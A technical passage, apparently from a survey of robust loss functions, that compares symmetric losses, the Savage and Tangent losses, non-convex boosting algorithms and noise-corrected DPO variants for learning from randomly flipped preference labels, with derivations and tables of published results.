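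In the published version of their paper, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), Mansour and colleagues attribute the failure to linear classifiers, not to the loss or the algorithm. But the failure requires both a convex potential and a restricted model. With the sigmoid loss, the same two-weight classifier classifies all four points correctly. Which of the two to treat as the cause depends mostly on which is easier to change, and in preference tuning that is usually the loss.

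A language model with billions of trainable weights is far less restricted than a two-weight classifier, so the theorem gives no direct reason to expect DPO to fail under random flips. The theorem applies more closely to a reward model whose only trainable part is a linear layer on fixed features.

Flexible models have a different problem because they can fit the flipped labels. Mansour and colleagues assume that training covers the whole domain, so the learner sees every point with correct and flipped labels in their true proportions, and they do not study generalisation. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair. A network that could set every margin separately would fit each flipped label exactly, under the sigmoid loss as well as the logistic. Real networks carry over what they learn from one pair to similar ones, but they can also memorise individual labels. Neither the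 theorem nor the reply to it settles how label flips affect such networks.

### The symmetric identity

Symmetric losses, for which f(m) + f(−m) is a constant K, resist random flips whatever the model class. Let m be the margin measured against the correct label. A flipped label turns the loss f(m) into f(−m), which is K − f(m), so the expected loss on noisy labels is

(1 − ε) E[f(m)] + ε E[K − f(m)] = (1 − 2ε) E[f(m)] + εK.

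If ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so the noisy loss is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. It therefore ranks all models in the same order and has the same minimiser. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) proves this for any model class, and using the result doesn't require knowing ε. At ε = ½, the noisy loss is the same for every model and the labels carry no information.

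The logistic loss satisfies f(−m) = f(m) + m instead. Substituting this into the same calculation gives a noisy loss of

E[f(m)] + ε E[m].

Random flips therefore act as a penalty on the average margin. The penalty falls most heavily on models that are confident and right.

This example compares two models on four pairs. Model A orders every pair correctly, with margins of 6, 1, 1 and 1. Model B gets one pair wrong, with margins of 1, 1, 1 and −1. The table gives their average losses with clean labels and with ε = 0.3.

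| | Logistic, clean | Logistic, 30% flips | Sigmoid, clean | Sigmoid, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.236 | 0.911 | 0.202 | 0.381 |
| Model B | 0.563 | 0.713 | 0.384 | 0.454 |

For the sigmoid loss, K is 1, so each model's noisy loss is 0.4 times its clean loss plus 0.3, and model A still has the lower loss. For the logistic loss, the noise adds 0.3 times the average margin, which is 0.3 × 2.25 = 0.675 for model A and only 0.15 for model B, so model B now has the lower loss.

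Training could fix this example by making model A less confident. Dividing all its margins by five lowers its noisy logistic loss to 0.65, while no rescaling brings model B's below 0.67. In Long and Servedio's dataset, rescaling is not enough, because weights small enough for the large-margin example are too small for the other points.

Van Rooyen and colleagues show that symmetry is also necessary for flips to preserve a loss's ranking of all models, including those that give random scores. The squared loss does not meet this stronger standard because flips can change which of two models has the lower squared loss, even though they do not change how the best linear model orders pairs.

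The identity concerns expected losses, and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) states that the guarantee holds in the limit of infinite data. With a finite dataset, noise still makes models harder to tell apart, because it shrinks every difference in their expected losses by the factor 1 − 2ε but does not shrink the random variation in their measured losses. At ε = 0.3, the differences are 40% of their original size, so telling two models apart takes roughly six times as many comparisons.

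If the flip rate varies from pair to pair, the factor 1 − 2ε moves inside the average, so pairs with noisier labels count for less and the minimiser can change. Ghosh and colleagues show that the minimiser does not change if some model has zero loss on clean labels. If the best clean loss is e instead, the model trained on noisy labels has a clean loss of at most e/(1 − 2ε_max), where ε_max is the highest flip rate of any pair. When ε_max is 40%, this bound is five times the best clean loss.

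The sigmoid loss never reaches zero, so Ghosh and colleagues add a steepness parameter that multiplies the score inside the loss. They prove that a steep enough sigmoid or ramp loss tolerates pair-dependent flips if some model in the class orders every pair correctly and every flip rate is below one half. The flip-rate condition is less strict than it sounds, because one can define the correct label as the one most judges would give and treat all disagreement as noise. The steepness parameter enters the formula as β enters the DPO margin, but changing β in DPO also changes how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference.

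### Ramp, sigmoid and unhinged losses

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes that "symmetric loss" has several meanings in this literature. In some papers, it means only that a loss treats the two classes alike, as the logistic loss does. Here it means that f(m) + f(−m) equals a constant K for every m. A nonnegative loss with this property cannot be convex unless it is constant. If f is convex, then K − f(−m) is concave. Since f(m) equals K − f(−m), f is both convex and concave, so it must be a straight line, and a line with nonzero slope eventually goes below zero.

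The ramp loss comes from work on support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that minimise the hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. It subtracts a second hinge from the first:

max(0, 1 − m) − max(0, −1 − m).

Below a margin of −1, the two slopes cancel and the loss stays at 2. Halving the formula gives the ramp loss with a maximum of 1. Experiments had found the ramp loss more robust than the SVM before Ghosh and colleagues explained the result theoretically.

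The two-hinge form also suggests a way to minimise the loss. Ghosh and colleagues start from the ordinary SVM solution, replace the second hinge with a straight line that matches it at the current solution, solve the resulting convex problem and repeat. In the next round, an example whose margin was below −1 no longer pulls its own margin upwards. In effect, the procedure fits an SVM, sets aside the examples that the SVM misclassifies by the most and refits.

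The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), is a smooth alternative that works with ordinary gradient descent. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that both losses are classification-calibrated. Nishimori and colleagues' SymPO method applies losses of this kind to preference tuning.

Van Rooyen and colleagues keep the loss convex by removing the hinge loss's floor at zero, which gives the unhinged loss, 1 − m. Up to scaling and added constants, it is the only loss that is both convex and symmetric. A flipped label on a confidently ordered pair still produces a large loss, but the losses on similar pairs with correct labels now become negative and fall just as fast as the loss on the flipped pair rises. In the four-point example, these negative losses offset the penalty that kept α₁ small under the logistic loss.

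The loss has no minimum, so the weights need a limit on their size. If the model is linear and the limit is on the sum of squared weights, the solution points in the direction of the average of label × features. In reward modelling, this is the average difference between the winners' features and the losers'. Flips multiply this average by 1 − 2ε but do not change its direction. On the four points, the direction is (1 + 3γ, 3γ), which classifies all of them correctly.

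Van Rooyen and colleagues also show that strong regularisation of this kind makes other convex losses behave like the unhinged loss, because it keeps every margin near zero, where any smooth loss is nearly linear. The hinge loss gives exactly the unhinged solution once the penalty is strong enough. By the same reasoning, DPO is nearly symmetric, and so protected against random flips, only while its margins are small. At a margin of 0.1, a flipped label has a gradient weight of 0.525 and a correct one 0.475. At a margin of 3, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05.

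### Experiments on small datasets

Ghosh and colleagues compared two symmetric losses, sigmoid and ramp, with an SVM and, on some datasets, with the squared loss. They flipped training labels and measured accuracy on clean test labels. The symmetric losses helped most on synthetic data with a geometry like Long and Servedio's. In one two-dimensional problem, each class had some examples near the boundary and others far from it. With 10% of labels flipped, the SVM's accuracy fell to 77.8%, while the symmetric losses stayed at 96% or more even with 40% flipped. On evenly spread, balanced classes in 20 dimensions, noise lowered the SVM only to 89.8% and the symmetric losses to 93%.

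Differences were smaller on real data. The table shows accuracy on two standard datasets, one of breast cancer cases and one of radar signals from the ionosphere.

| Dataset and flip rate | Ramp | Sigmoid | SVM (hinge) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| Breast cancer, 20% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Breast cancer, 40% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% | 88.1% |
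| Ionosphere, 0% | 84.7% | 83.1% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Ionosphere, 20% | 81.2% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 81.9% |
| Ionosphere, 40% | 75.1% | 74.2% | 70.3% | 69.2% |

At 20% flips, the symmetric losses beat the SVM by one to three percentage points and were about level with the squared loss. At 40%, they beat both by roughly four to six points. Accuracy varied by several points between random splits of the data, so the small differences mean little. If 10% to 25% of preference labels are wrong, as the agreement figures for human labellers suggest, symmetric losses would probably bring a modest benefit. But these results come from simple classifiers trained on a few hundred examples. Ghosh and colleagues also ran gradient descent from three starting points and kept the best result, which would take a lot of compute for a language model.

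Van Rooyen and colleagues compared the unhinged loss with the hinge loss and the t-logistic loss, a non-convex relative of the logistic loss. They used samples of 800 examples from Long and Servedio's distribution. The table gives the average test error over 125 trials.

| Flip rate | Hinge | t-logistic | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
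| 30% | 38% | 22% | 0% |
| 40% | 42% | 22% | 0% |
| 49% | 47% | 39% | 34% |

Non-convexity alone does not make a loss robust to random label flips. The t-logistic loss, which is non-convex, was robust when 20% of labels were flipped but not when 30% were. Van Rooyen and colleagues present evidence that several other non-convex losses are not robust with linear models either.

On real datasets, the unhinged loss did best when noise was high. With 40% of labels flipped on the iris dataset, its error was 13%, compared with 35% for the hinge loss and 24% for the t-logistic loss. On another dataset, the hinge loss did better until about a fifth of the labels were flipped. Its error rose from 5% with clean labels to 15% with 10% flipped and 21% with 20% flipped, while the unhinged loss's error stayed at 19%.

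### Robust but inaccurate

The definition of robustness requires only that flipped labels do no additional harm, so a loss can be robust and still useless. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, constructed a case where this is true of the unhinged loss. A quarter of the examples are at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)), and half at (γ, −2γ). All have positive labels, and the weights (1, 0) classify every one correctly.

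The unhinged solution points along the average of the examples, which for γ = 0.05 is about (0.29, 0.20). The score of the points at (0.05, −0.10) is then 0.05 × 0.29 − 0.10 × 0.20, or about −0.006. The classifier gets half the examples wrong even with no flipped labels, and flips don't make it any worse. The same happens for every positive γ below 0.0901.

This happens because the unhinged loss has a constant slope, so raising the margin of a correctly ordered pair reduces the loss as much as raising the margin of a wrongly ordered pair by the same amount. The two distant groups of points therefore keep influencing the classifier after it classifies them correctly, and together they outweigh the half that it misclassifies. A convex loss such as the logistic avoids this on clean data because its slope approaches zero at large positive margins.

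The sigmoid and ramp losses also have that fading slope, and with large enough weights they classify all of these points correctly. But if regularisation keeps the margins small, both losses are nearly linear and have the same fault as the unhinged loss. Their advantage depends on margins growing large enough to reach the flat parts of the curve, where gradients are weakest.

Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has been reasonably accurate on natural data. They relate it to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that often works well despite crude assumptions. Their example rules out a general guarantee of accuracy, but it does not show that failures are common.

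### Why no symmetric loss is proper

Symmetric losses preserve the order of two responses at the expense of how strongly people prefer one to the other. The conflict follows from a condition in Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*. Let q be the model's estimate of the probability that response A wins, and let ℓ_A(q) and ℓ_B(q) be the losses when the label favours A and B. If both are differentiable, the loss is proper in their sense only if

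−ℓ_A′(q)/(1 − q) = ℓ_B′(q)/q = w(q)

for some function w that is never negative. Symmetry makes ℓ_A + ℓ_B constant, so ℓ_B′ = −ℓ_A′. The condition then becomes w(q)(1 − q) = w(q)q, which forces w(q) to be zero everywhere except at q = ½. A loss with all its weight at one half is a multiple of the 0-1 loss. It checks which side of one half the estimate falls on and ignores everything else.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins 73% of clean comparisons when the reward gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. If 30% of labels are flipped at random (ε = 0.3), these shares fall to 59% and 68%. The margins that minimize the logistic loss then shrink from 1 and 3 to 0.37 and 0.76, but the stronger preference still has the larger margin. Someone who knew the flip rate could recover the original gaps. Under the sigmoid and ramp losses, the best margins are the same for both pairs.

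Reid and Williamson argue that a proper loss cannot be a robust way to estimate probabilities, because a loss that recovers the true probability from clean labels will recover the distorted probability from noisy ones. They prove this for all convex proper losses and note that non-convex losses can fail in the same way. A loss can therefore recover the noisy probability or only which response wins, but it cannot recover the clean probability without knowledge of the noise.

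Preference strength still has some effect on training with a symmetric loss, because each pair's expected loss contains the factor 2p − 1, where p is the share of labels that favour the better response. When a model cannot order every pair correctly, a pair with a 95–5 split counts nine times as much as one with a 55–45 split. This weighting affects which pairs the model gets right, but the margins still do not measure preference strength.

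How much it matters to lose information about preference strength depends on how the reward is used. Choosing the better of two responses requires only their order. The standard RLHF policy also depends on the size of the reward gap, because it multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). At β = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by 2.7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. A reward model trained with a symmetric loss can identify which response should gain probability, but the labels no longer determine how much.

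## The Savage loss and robust boosting

Unlike symmetric losses, the Savage loss is proper, so it preserves the strength of each preference. Its gradient weight still shrinks on labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions. In *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos derived it for boosting, where wrong labels are especially harmful.

### How boosting magnifies wrong labels

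Boosting algorithms build their weighted vote in rounds. In each round, the algorithm fits a weak classifier, which may be only slightly better than chance, to weighted training data. It then gives the classifier a vote that depends on its accuracy and raises the weights of the examples the classifier got wrong. An example's margin is the total vote for its label minus the total vote against it. In *A more robust boosting algorithm*, Freund (2009) defines an example's weight as minus the slope of the loss at its margin, so boosting weights are the same as gradient weights in preference tuning.

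AdaBoost's exponential loss gives an example with margin m a weight of e^(−m). If a weak classifier errs on 30% of the weighted data, AdaBoost gives it a vote of ½ log(0.7/0.3), or 0.42. If ten such classifiers get an easy example right, its margin is 4.2. An identical example with a flipped label has a margin of −4.2 and about 4,800 times the weight, so later classifiers increasingly have to fit the wrong labels. Under LogitBoost's logistic loss, the ratio at these margins is only 69, but Long and Servedio proved that random flips can still make it fail.

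### Deriving the loss from its minimum

The usual way to design a loss is to choose f(m) and then derive the best margin and the lowest expected loss. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos do the reverse, using the statistician Leonard Savage's 1971 results on how to reward forecasters for honest probabilities.

Let p be the share of labels that favour response A, and let q be the model's estimate of p. Let C(p) be the lowest expected loss, which a proper loss reaches at q = p. For a fixed estimate q, the expected loss is a straight line in p, because it is p times the loss when the label favours A plus (1 − p) times the loss when it favours B. This line must touch the curve C at p = q and never go below it, so it is the tangent to C at q. Its height at p = 1 is the loss when the label favours A:

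ℓ_A(q) = C(q) + (1 − q) C′(q).

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos choose C(q) = q(1 − q), the smooth curve in their comparison that best approximates the lowest possible error rate, min(q, 1 − q). Its slope is 1 − 2q, so

ℓ_A(q) = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)(1 − 2q) = (1 − q)².

The remaining choice is the link, which converts margins into probabilities. The logistic link, q = σ(m), gives the Savage loss:

f(m) = (1 − σ(m))² = σ(−m)² = 1/(1 + e^m)².

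The original paper uses e^(2m) instead of e^m, which only rescales the margin. The loss cannot exceed 1, because it is the squared error of a probability. It is not symmetric, since f(m) + f(−m) rises from ½ at a margin of zero toward 1 at large margins.

Combining the same C with the linear link q = (1 + m)/2 gives (1 − m)²/4, which is the squared loss of IPO up to a constant factor. With this link, the estimated "probability" can go below 0 or above 1, so its squared error is unbounded.

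The curvature of C determines how hard a contradicted label pulls. By a formula that Reid and Williamson give for proper losses, ℓ_A changes with q at the rate −(1 − q)w(q), where w(q) = −C″(q). Under the logistic link, q changes with the margin at the rate q(1 − q), so the gradient weight is

(1 − q) · q(1 − q) · w(q).

For the logistic loss, w(q) is 1/(q(1 − q)), which cancels the factor q(1 − q) and leaves a weight of 1 − q. This weight tends to 1 as q, the model's probability that the label is right, approaches zero. For the Savage loss, w(q) is always 2, so the weight is 2q(1 − q)², which tends to zero in the same limit. It peaks at q = ⅓, where the margin is −log 2, or about −0.69. The peak weight is about 0.30, only slightly above the 0.25 at a margin of zero.

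Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos argue that f need not be convex as long as C is concave. This is right for a single pair, because the expected Savage loss, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), falls until q reaches p and then rises, so its only minimum is at q = p. But a model's weights affect many pairs at once, and a sum of such curves can have separate local minima even in a linear model, which cannot happen with a sum of convex losses.

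### What flipped labels do to the minimum

Flipping labels at rate ε = 0.2 changes the share of labels favouring A from p to 0.2 + 0.6p, which changes the margin that minimises the expected loss.

| Clean share for A | Best margin, clean | Share after 20% flips | Best margin after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |
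| 100% | no limit | 80% | 1.39 |

The order of each pair stays the same, but the estimates shrink and none can exceed 1.39. The logistic loss has the same optimal margins, so switching from it to the Savage loss corrects nothing if the model can fit every pair separately and has enough labels on each.

The Savage and logistic losses differ in how much the expected loss rises when the margin moves away from its best value. Suppose one response in a pair is correct and labels are flipped with probability ε = 0.2. Under the Savage loss, letting the margin grow without limit raises the expected loss only ε², or 0.04, above its minimum. Under the logistic loss, a margin of 10 already raises it by 1.5.

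That difference matters when pairs share weights. On Long and Servedio's four points, with γ = 0.01 and 10% of labels flipped, the weights that minimise the logistic loss misclassify both penalizers and have an average expected Savage loss of 0.195. The weights (220, 0) classify every point correctly and have an average expected Savage loss of 0.093. The Savage loss is therefore lower for the better classifier here, but because it isn't symmetric, this isn't guaranteed on other datasets.

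The drawback of the Savage loss is that its minimum is flatter than that of the logistic loss. The curvature at the best margin is 2p²(1 − p)² for the Savage loss and p(1 − p) for the logistic loss. The Savage loss therefore has half the curvature of the logistic loss when labels split evenly, but only about a fiftieth when 99% of them agree. In the second case, the labels only weakly constrain the size of the margin, even though the loss is proper.

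### SavageBoost

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos tested SavageBoost, a boosting algorithm, on ten small binary classification datasets, including several medical datasets, one of sonar signals and one of tic-tac-toe positions. They compared it with AdaBoost, LogitBoost and RealBoost, a version of AdaBoost whose weak classifiers output real numbers. They used five-fold validation, contaminated the data with varying shares of outliers, and limited each algorithm to 50 rounds. The table gives the average error over the ten datasets.

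| Outliers | SavageBoost | LogitBoost | RealBoost | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.2% | 21.0% | 24.0% | 24.6% |
| 5% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| 40% | 25.9% | 31.7% | 33.2% | 38.2% |

SavageBoost was already ahead without added outliers, so only part of its lead at 40% outliers reflects robustness. Its error rose by 6.7 percentage points between 0% and 40%, compared with 10.8 for LogitBoost and 13.6 for AdaBoost. At 0% and 5%, SavageBoost and LogitBoost each had the lowest error on four of the ten datasets. At 40%, SavageBoost had the lowest error on six and LogitBoost on three. Without added outliers, SavageBoost converged in an average of 25 rounds, while LogitBoost used all 50.

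It is unclear whether the published algorithm minimises the Savage loss. Its update multiplies an example's weight by e^(yG), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and G is the new classifier's output. This increases the weight of examples that the classifier gets right, the reverse of normal boosting. Changing the sign of the exponent would turn the algorithm into RealBoost, because the exponential loss and the original form of the Savage loss have the same best margin. But SavageBoost and RealBoost had different error rates, so the printed rule does not show which weights the experiments used.

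### The Tangent loss

Masnadi-Shirazi, Mahadevan and Vasconcelos (2010), in *On the Design of Robust Classifiers for Computer Vision*, argued that a robust loss should penalise large positive margins as well as large negative ones. An example far on the correct side of the boundary can also distort a classifier. Their Tangent loss starts from 4q(1 − q), four times the curve behind the Savage loss, and uses the link q = ½ + arctan(m). The tangent formula then gives

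f(m) = 4(1 − q)² = (2 arctan(m) − 1)².

The loss is zero at a margin of 0.55 and rises on both sides. It approaches 17.2 for very negative margins and 4.6 for very positive ones. Beyond a margin of 1.56, a correctly classified example has a higher loss than one with a margin of zero. The squared loss also penalises large correct margins, but its penalty grows without limit.

The penalty arises because the estimated "probability" can range from −1.07 to 2.07, and anything above 1 counts as an error. Toka and Cetin (2018), in *A Correction on TangentBoost Algorithm*, rescale the estimates to lie between 0 and 1, but the rescaled values are not accurate probabilities. If every label favours A, the margin that minimises the original loss is 0.55, where the rescaled estimate is only 66% rather than 100%.

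The 2010 paper reports that TangentBoost, the matching boosting algorithm, consistently did better than earlier boosting methods at scene classification, object tracking and a third vision task. Toka and Cetin found smaller benefits on ordinary data. Their corrected version classified 85.8% of credit applications correctly with 15% of training labels wrong, compared with 85.0% to 85.4% for four methods that used the exponential or logistic loss. On a chess dataset with clean, separable labels, it reached only 93.8%, while the others exceeded 98%.

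### BrownBoost and RobustBoost

Under the Savage and Tangent losses, a given margin has the same gradient weight throughout training, even though a very negative margin early on may only mean that the model has not learned much yet. Freund's boosting algorithms instead use a loss that changes over time, so that a misclassified example gets little weight only when it is unlikely to be classified correctly by the end of training.

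The first of them, boost-by-majority, fixes the number of rounds in advance and gives every weak classifier an equal vote. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, define its loss by working backwards from the last round. The loss is the probability that the final vote will get an example wrong if each remaining vote is right with a fixed probability, such as 60%. At 60%, an example that is 12 votes behind with 100 rounds left will gain 20 votes on average, so it still has weight. With 10 rounds left, it cannot catch up, and its weight is zero.

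Real weak classifiers vary in accuracy, so giving them equal votes is wasteful. Freund (2001), in *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm*, solved this with BrownBoost, which treats each round as a tiny step and models the steps with the equations of Brownian motion. The user chooses an error target, which is the share of training examples that the algorithm may give up on. This target sets a time budget c through the equation target = 1 − erf(√c), where erf is the error function. A target of 10% gives c = 1.35. The UXL Foundation's software library documentation, *BrownBoost Classifier*, gives the same rule.

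Each round of BrownBoost has four steps:

1. Give every example the weight exp(−(m + s)²/c), where s is the time left.
2. Fit a weak classifier that beats chance on the weighted data.
3. Solve two linked equations for the classifier's vote and the time it uses up.
4. Update the margins and subtract the time used, stopping when none is left.

The weight peaks at a margin of −s, where s is the remaining time, so the peak moves towards zero as training proceeds. With a 10% error target and half the time left, examples at margins of 0, −1 and −3 have weights of 0.71, 0.93 and 0.02. At the end, their weights are 1, 0.48 and 0.001. A moderately wrong example therefore gets more weight halfway through than at the end. As the error target approaches zero, the time budget becomes infinite and BrownBoost turns into AdaBoost.

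RobustBoost, from Freund's 2009 paper, adds a margin target θ and counts examples whose margins fall below it, rather than counting wrong predictions. Its weights form a bell curve over the margins. As the algorithm's time runs from 0 to 1, the centre of the curve moves from a negative margin to θ, and its width shrinks from about 2.5 to a small final value, which Freund set to 0.1. Each round also shrinks all existing margins slightly, so that the algorithm cannot meet the margin target just by scaling up the votes.

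RobustBoost keeps the total loss constant as it runs. At the start, every margin is zero and every example's loss equals the error target. At the end, the loss is close to 1 for margins below θ and close to 0 for margins above it, so the average loss is roughly the share of examples below θ. If the algorithm finishes, that share must therefore be close to the error target. If the target is too low, time stops advancing and the algorithm never finishes.

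### Tests with flipped labels

Freund tested RobustBoost on the 21-feature dataset from Long and Servedio's experiments, with 800 examples and 10% of labels flipped. Measured against the clean labels, the error was 24.3% for AdaBoost and 22.6% for LogitBoost. RobustBoost's error was 5.5% with θ = 0 and 0.9% with θ = 0.2. The difference was smaller on a second synthetic problem, where the label depends on whether five random numbers add up to at least 2.5. With 20% of labels flipped, the error was 15.6% for AdaBoost, 11.2% for LogitBoost and 6.5% for RobustBoost. Freund attributes the smaller gap to the symmetry of the data, which reduces the bias from examples with large negative margins.

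Cheamanunkul and colleagues repeated the first test with 1,600 examples and more noise. The table gives test error against the true labels.

| Labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

This dataset was designed to make convex losses fail. On a variant with wider margins and 30% of labels flipped, the error was only 12% for AdaBoost and 11% for LogitBoost, compared with 4% for BrownBoost and 3% for RobustBoost.

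The non-convex methods depend heavily on the error target. With 20% of labels flipped, Cheamanunkul and colleagues compared targets of 18% and 22%. At 18%, both algorithms stalled about a quarter of the way through their time and misclassified 34% of the training examples, measured against the clean labels. At 22%, they misclassified none. The researchers recommend a target slightly above the noise rate, but estimates of the noise rate in preference data differ by far more than the four points between these targets. For the results in the table, they instead started with a target of zero and raised it slightly whenever the algorithm stalled.

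On real data, the benefit was small and sometimes came with worse performance on clean labels. On Satimage, a dataset of 6,435 examples, BrownBoost had an area under the ROC curve of 0.975 and LogitBoost 0.970 when trained on the full training set with 20% of labels flipped. This area measures ranking quality and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With clean labels, LogitBoost was ahead by 0.983 to 0.977. The paper states that BrownBoost and RobustBoost significantly beat LogitBoost in every setting, but its own results for clean Satimage data contradict this.

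An independent comparison by McDonald, Hand and Eckley, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Boosting Algorithms on Real Data Sets*, was less favourable to non-convex losses. They mislabelled 20% of the examples in four datasets. BrownBoost had a lower test error than AdaBoost on all four, but LogitBoost did about as well as BrownBoost on three and had a lower error on the fourth, 24.7% against 28.0%. McDonald and colleagues also gave BrownBoost an advantage by calculating its time budget from the true noise rate. In these tests, letting the gradient weight fall to zero added little to the benefit of capping it.

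### Gradient tails and breakdown

Li and Bradic (2015), in *Boosting in the presence of outliers*, wanted a non-convex booster without an error target. Their Arch Boost algorithm sets each example's weight to the exact slope of a fixed loss. In each round, it estimates class probabilities from the weighted data, converts them to log-odds and searches for the best step size. The losses they propose form a family:

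f(m) = 2^k/(1 + e^m)^k, with k > 1.

At k = 2, this loss is four times the Savage loss, so their ARB-2 is a more direct test of the Savage loss than SavageBoost is. At k = 1, it is twice the sigmoid loss, which they exclude because its expected value has no minimum at a finite margin.

The exponent k controls the tradeoff between a well-defined minimum and resistance to wrong labels. The gradient weight peaks at a margin of −log k, so a larger k puts more weight on contradicted labels. The best margin is log(p/(1 − p))/(k − 1), where p is the fraction of labels that favour A. When p is 80%, the best margin is 1.39 at k = 2, 2.77 at k = 1.5 and 13.9 at k = 1.1. As k approaches 1, the loss becomes nearly symmetric and the best margin grows without bound.

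Li and Bradic analyse robustness in two ways. The first is a bound on the influence function, made up of a constant and a term proportional to the gradient weight of the contaminating example. For this family, unlike for the logistic and exponential losses, that term vanishes as the example's margin becomes very negative. The proof requires bounded features, label probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1, and a fitted model close to the best possible one. Because the constant remains, the theorem bounds an outlier's influence but does not prove that it falls to zero.

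Their second analysis concerns breakdown, which in classical statistics is the share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off. A classifier can be useless without having extreme weights, so Li and Bradic ask when a boosting step still lowers the loss on the clean examples. Suppose a decision tree sorts examples into regions, and a share r of the total weight in one region has the majority label. The step is safe if, in every region, the outliers' total weight is at most

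(r − ½)/(1 − r)

times the clean examples' total weight. If r is 60%, the outliers can have a quarter as much weight as the clean examples. If r is 80%, they can have one and a half times as much.

The condition applies to any loss in their framework, and the choice of loss affects whether it holds by changing the examples' weights. If an example's label has a true probability of 0.1%, its weight at the best margin, relative to an example on the boundary, is about 32 under the exponential loss, 2 under the logistic loss and 0.008 under the Savage loss. But the condition compares outliers with clean examples in the same region, whose weights also shrink. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, flipped labels had 97% of the weight under both the Savage and logistic losses, and the condition fails for both in a region like that.

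Cutting off the tail of a steep loss was not enough in the experiments. An exponential loss that becomes flat below a margin of −2 barely improved on AdaBoost. Examples just above that cutoff still get 7.4 times the weight of examples at a margin of zero.

On Long and Servedio's 21-feature data with 10% of labels flipped, ARB-2 had an error of 0.02% against the clean labels, compared with 0.21% for RobustBoost and 22.6% for LogitBoost. It broke down at a flip rate of about 15%. Lowering k to 1.5 or 1.3 raised the breakdown point to about 20%, but at k = 1.3 the algorithm made errors even with clean labels. The Savage loss therefore tolerates moderate noise on this dataset, whereas the symmetric unhinged loss made no errors on a similar dataset with 40% of labels flipped.

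Li and Bradic also compared the algorithms on three real datasets. The table gives test error on the largest, which contains measurements from electric motors.

| Labels flipped | ARB-2 (Savage) | ARB-1.5 | RobustBoost | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 9.7% | 8.8% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 14.2% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 17.9% |

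The Savage loss did best on clean labels, but the loss closer to symmetry did better when some labels were wrong. Li and Bradic say their method has an advantage over RobustBoost because it needs no error target, and they say that k is not a tuning parameter. In these results, though, the best k depends on the noise rate, so choosing it still requires some knowledge of how many labels are wrong.

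## Correcting for noise while keeping a convex loss

Someone who knows the flip rate can correct for it and keep the loss convex. The two standard corrections each add a straight line to the logistic loss, sloping upwards in one and downwards in the other. A straight line has no curvature, so the corrections change the gradient that each comparison contributes but leave the curvature of the loss the same.

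### What flips do to DPO

Because the logistic loss is proper, DPO with enough labels and a flexible policy fits the share of noisy labels that favor A over B, P + (1 − 2P)ε, instead of the true preference probability P, where ε is the flip rate. For a 95% preference and 20% flips, that share is 77%, which gives a margin of 1.21 instead of 2.94. At β = 0.1, training raises A's log-probability relative to B's by 12.1 instead of the correct 29.4.

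*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for undoing this distortion. If the fitted odds are O, the true odds are (O − a)/(1 − aO), where a = ε/(1 − ε). In the example, a is 0.25 and the fitted odds are 77 to 23, or 3.35, so the formula gives true odds of 95 to 5, or 19. This works only if the model has fitted the noisy share accurately, which is unlikely with one label per pair. Most methods therefore build the correction into the loss.

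### Conservative and robust DPO

The natural starting point is the probability of the observed label, (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). Its negative logarithm is the bounded, non-convex likelihood loss that Song and colleagues studied for logistic regression. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, replaces the logarithm of this average with the average of the logarithms. As Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out, Jensen's inequality makes the result an upper bound on the likelihood loss. Since log(1 + e^m) equals log(1 + e^(−m)) + m, the cDPO loss is

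(1 − ε) log(1 + e^(−m)) + ε log(1 + e^m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) + εm.

Unlike plain DPO, cDPO has a finite best margin even if all the observed labels on a pair agree. The best margin is log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 for ε = 10% and 0.41 for ε = 40%. This limits how confidently a model can memorise a single label, right or wrong.

But cDPO increases the bias instead of removing it. Random flips already add ε times the average margin to the expected logistic loss, and cDPO adds a second penalty of the same kind. In the example above, flips lower the fitted probability from 95% to 77%, and cDPO lowers it further, to 66%.

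Robust DPO (rDPO) reverses the sign of the correction. Chowdhury and colleagues look for a loss g whose average over correct and flipped labels equals the clean logistic loss f:

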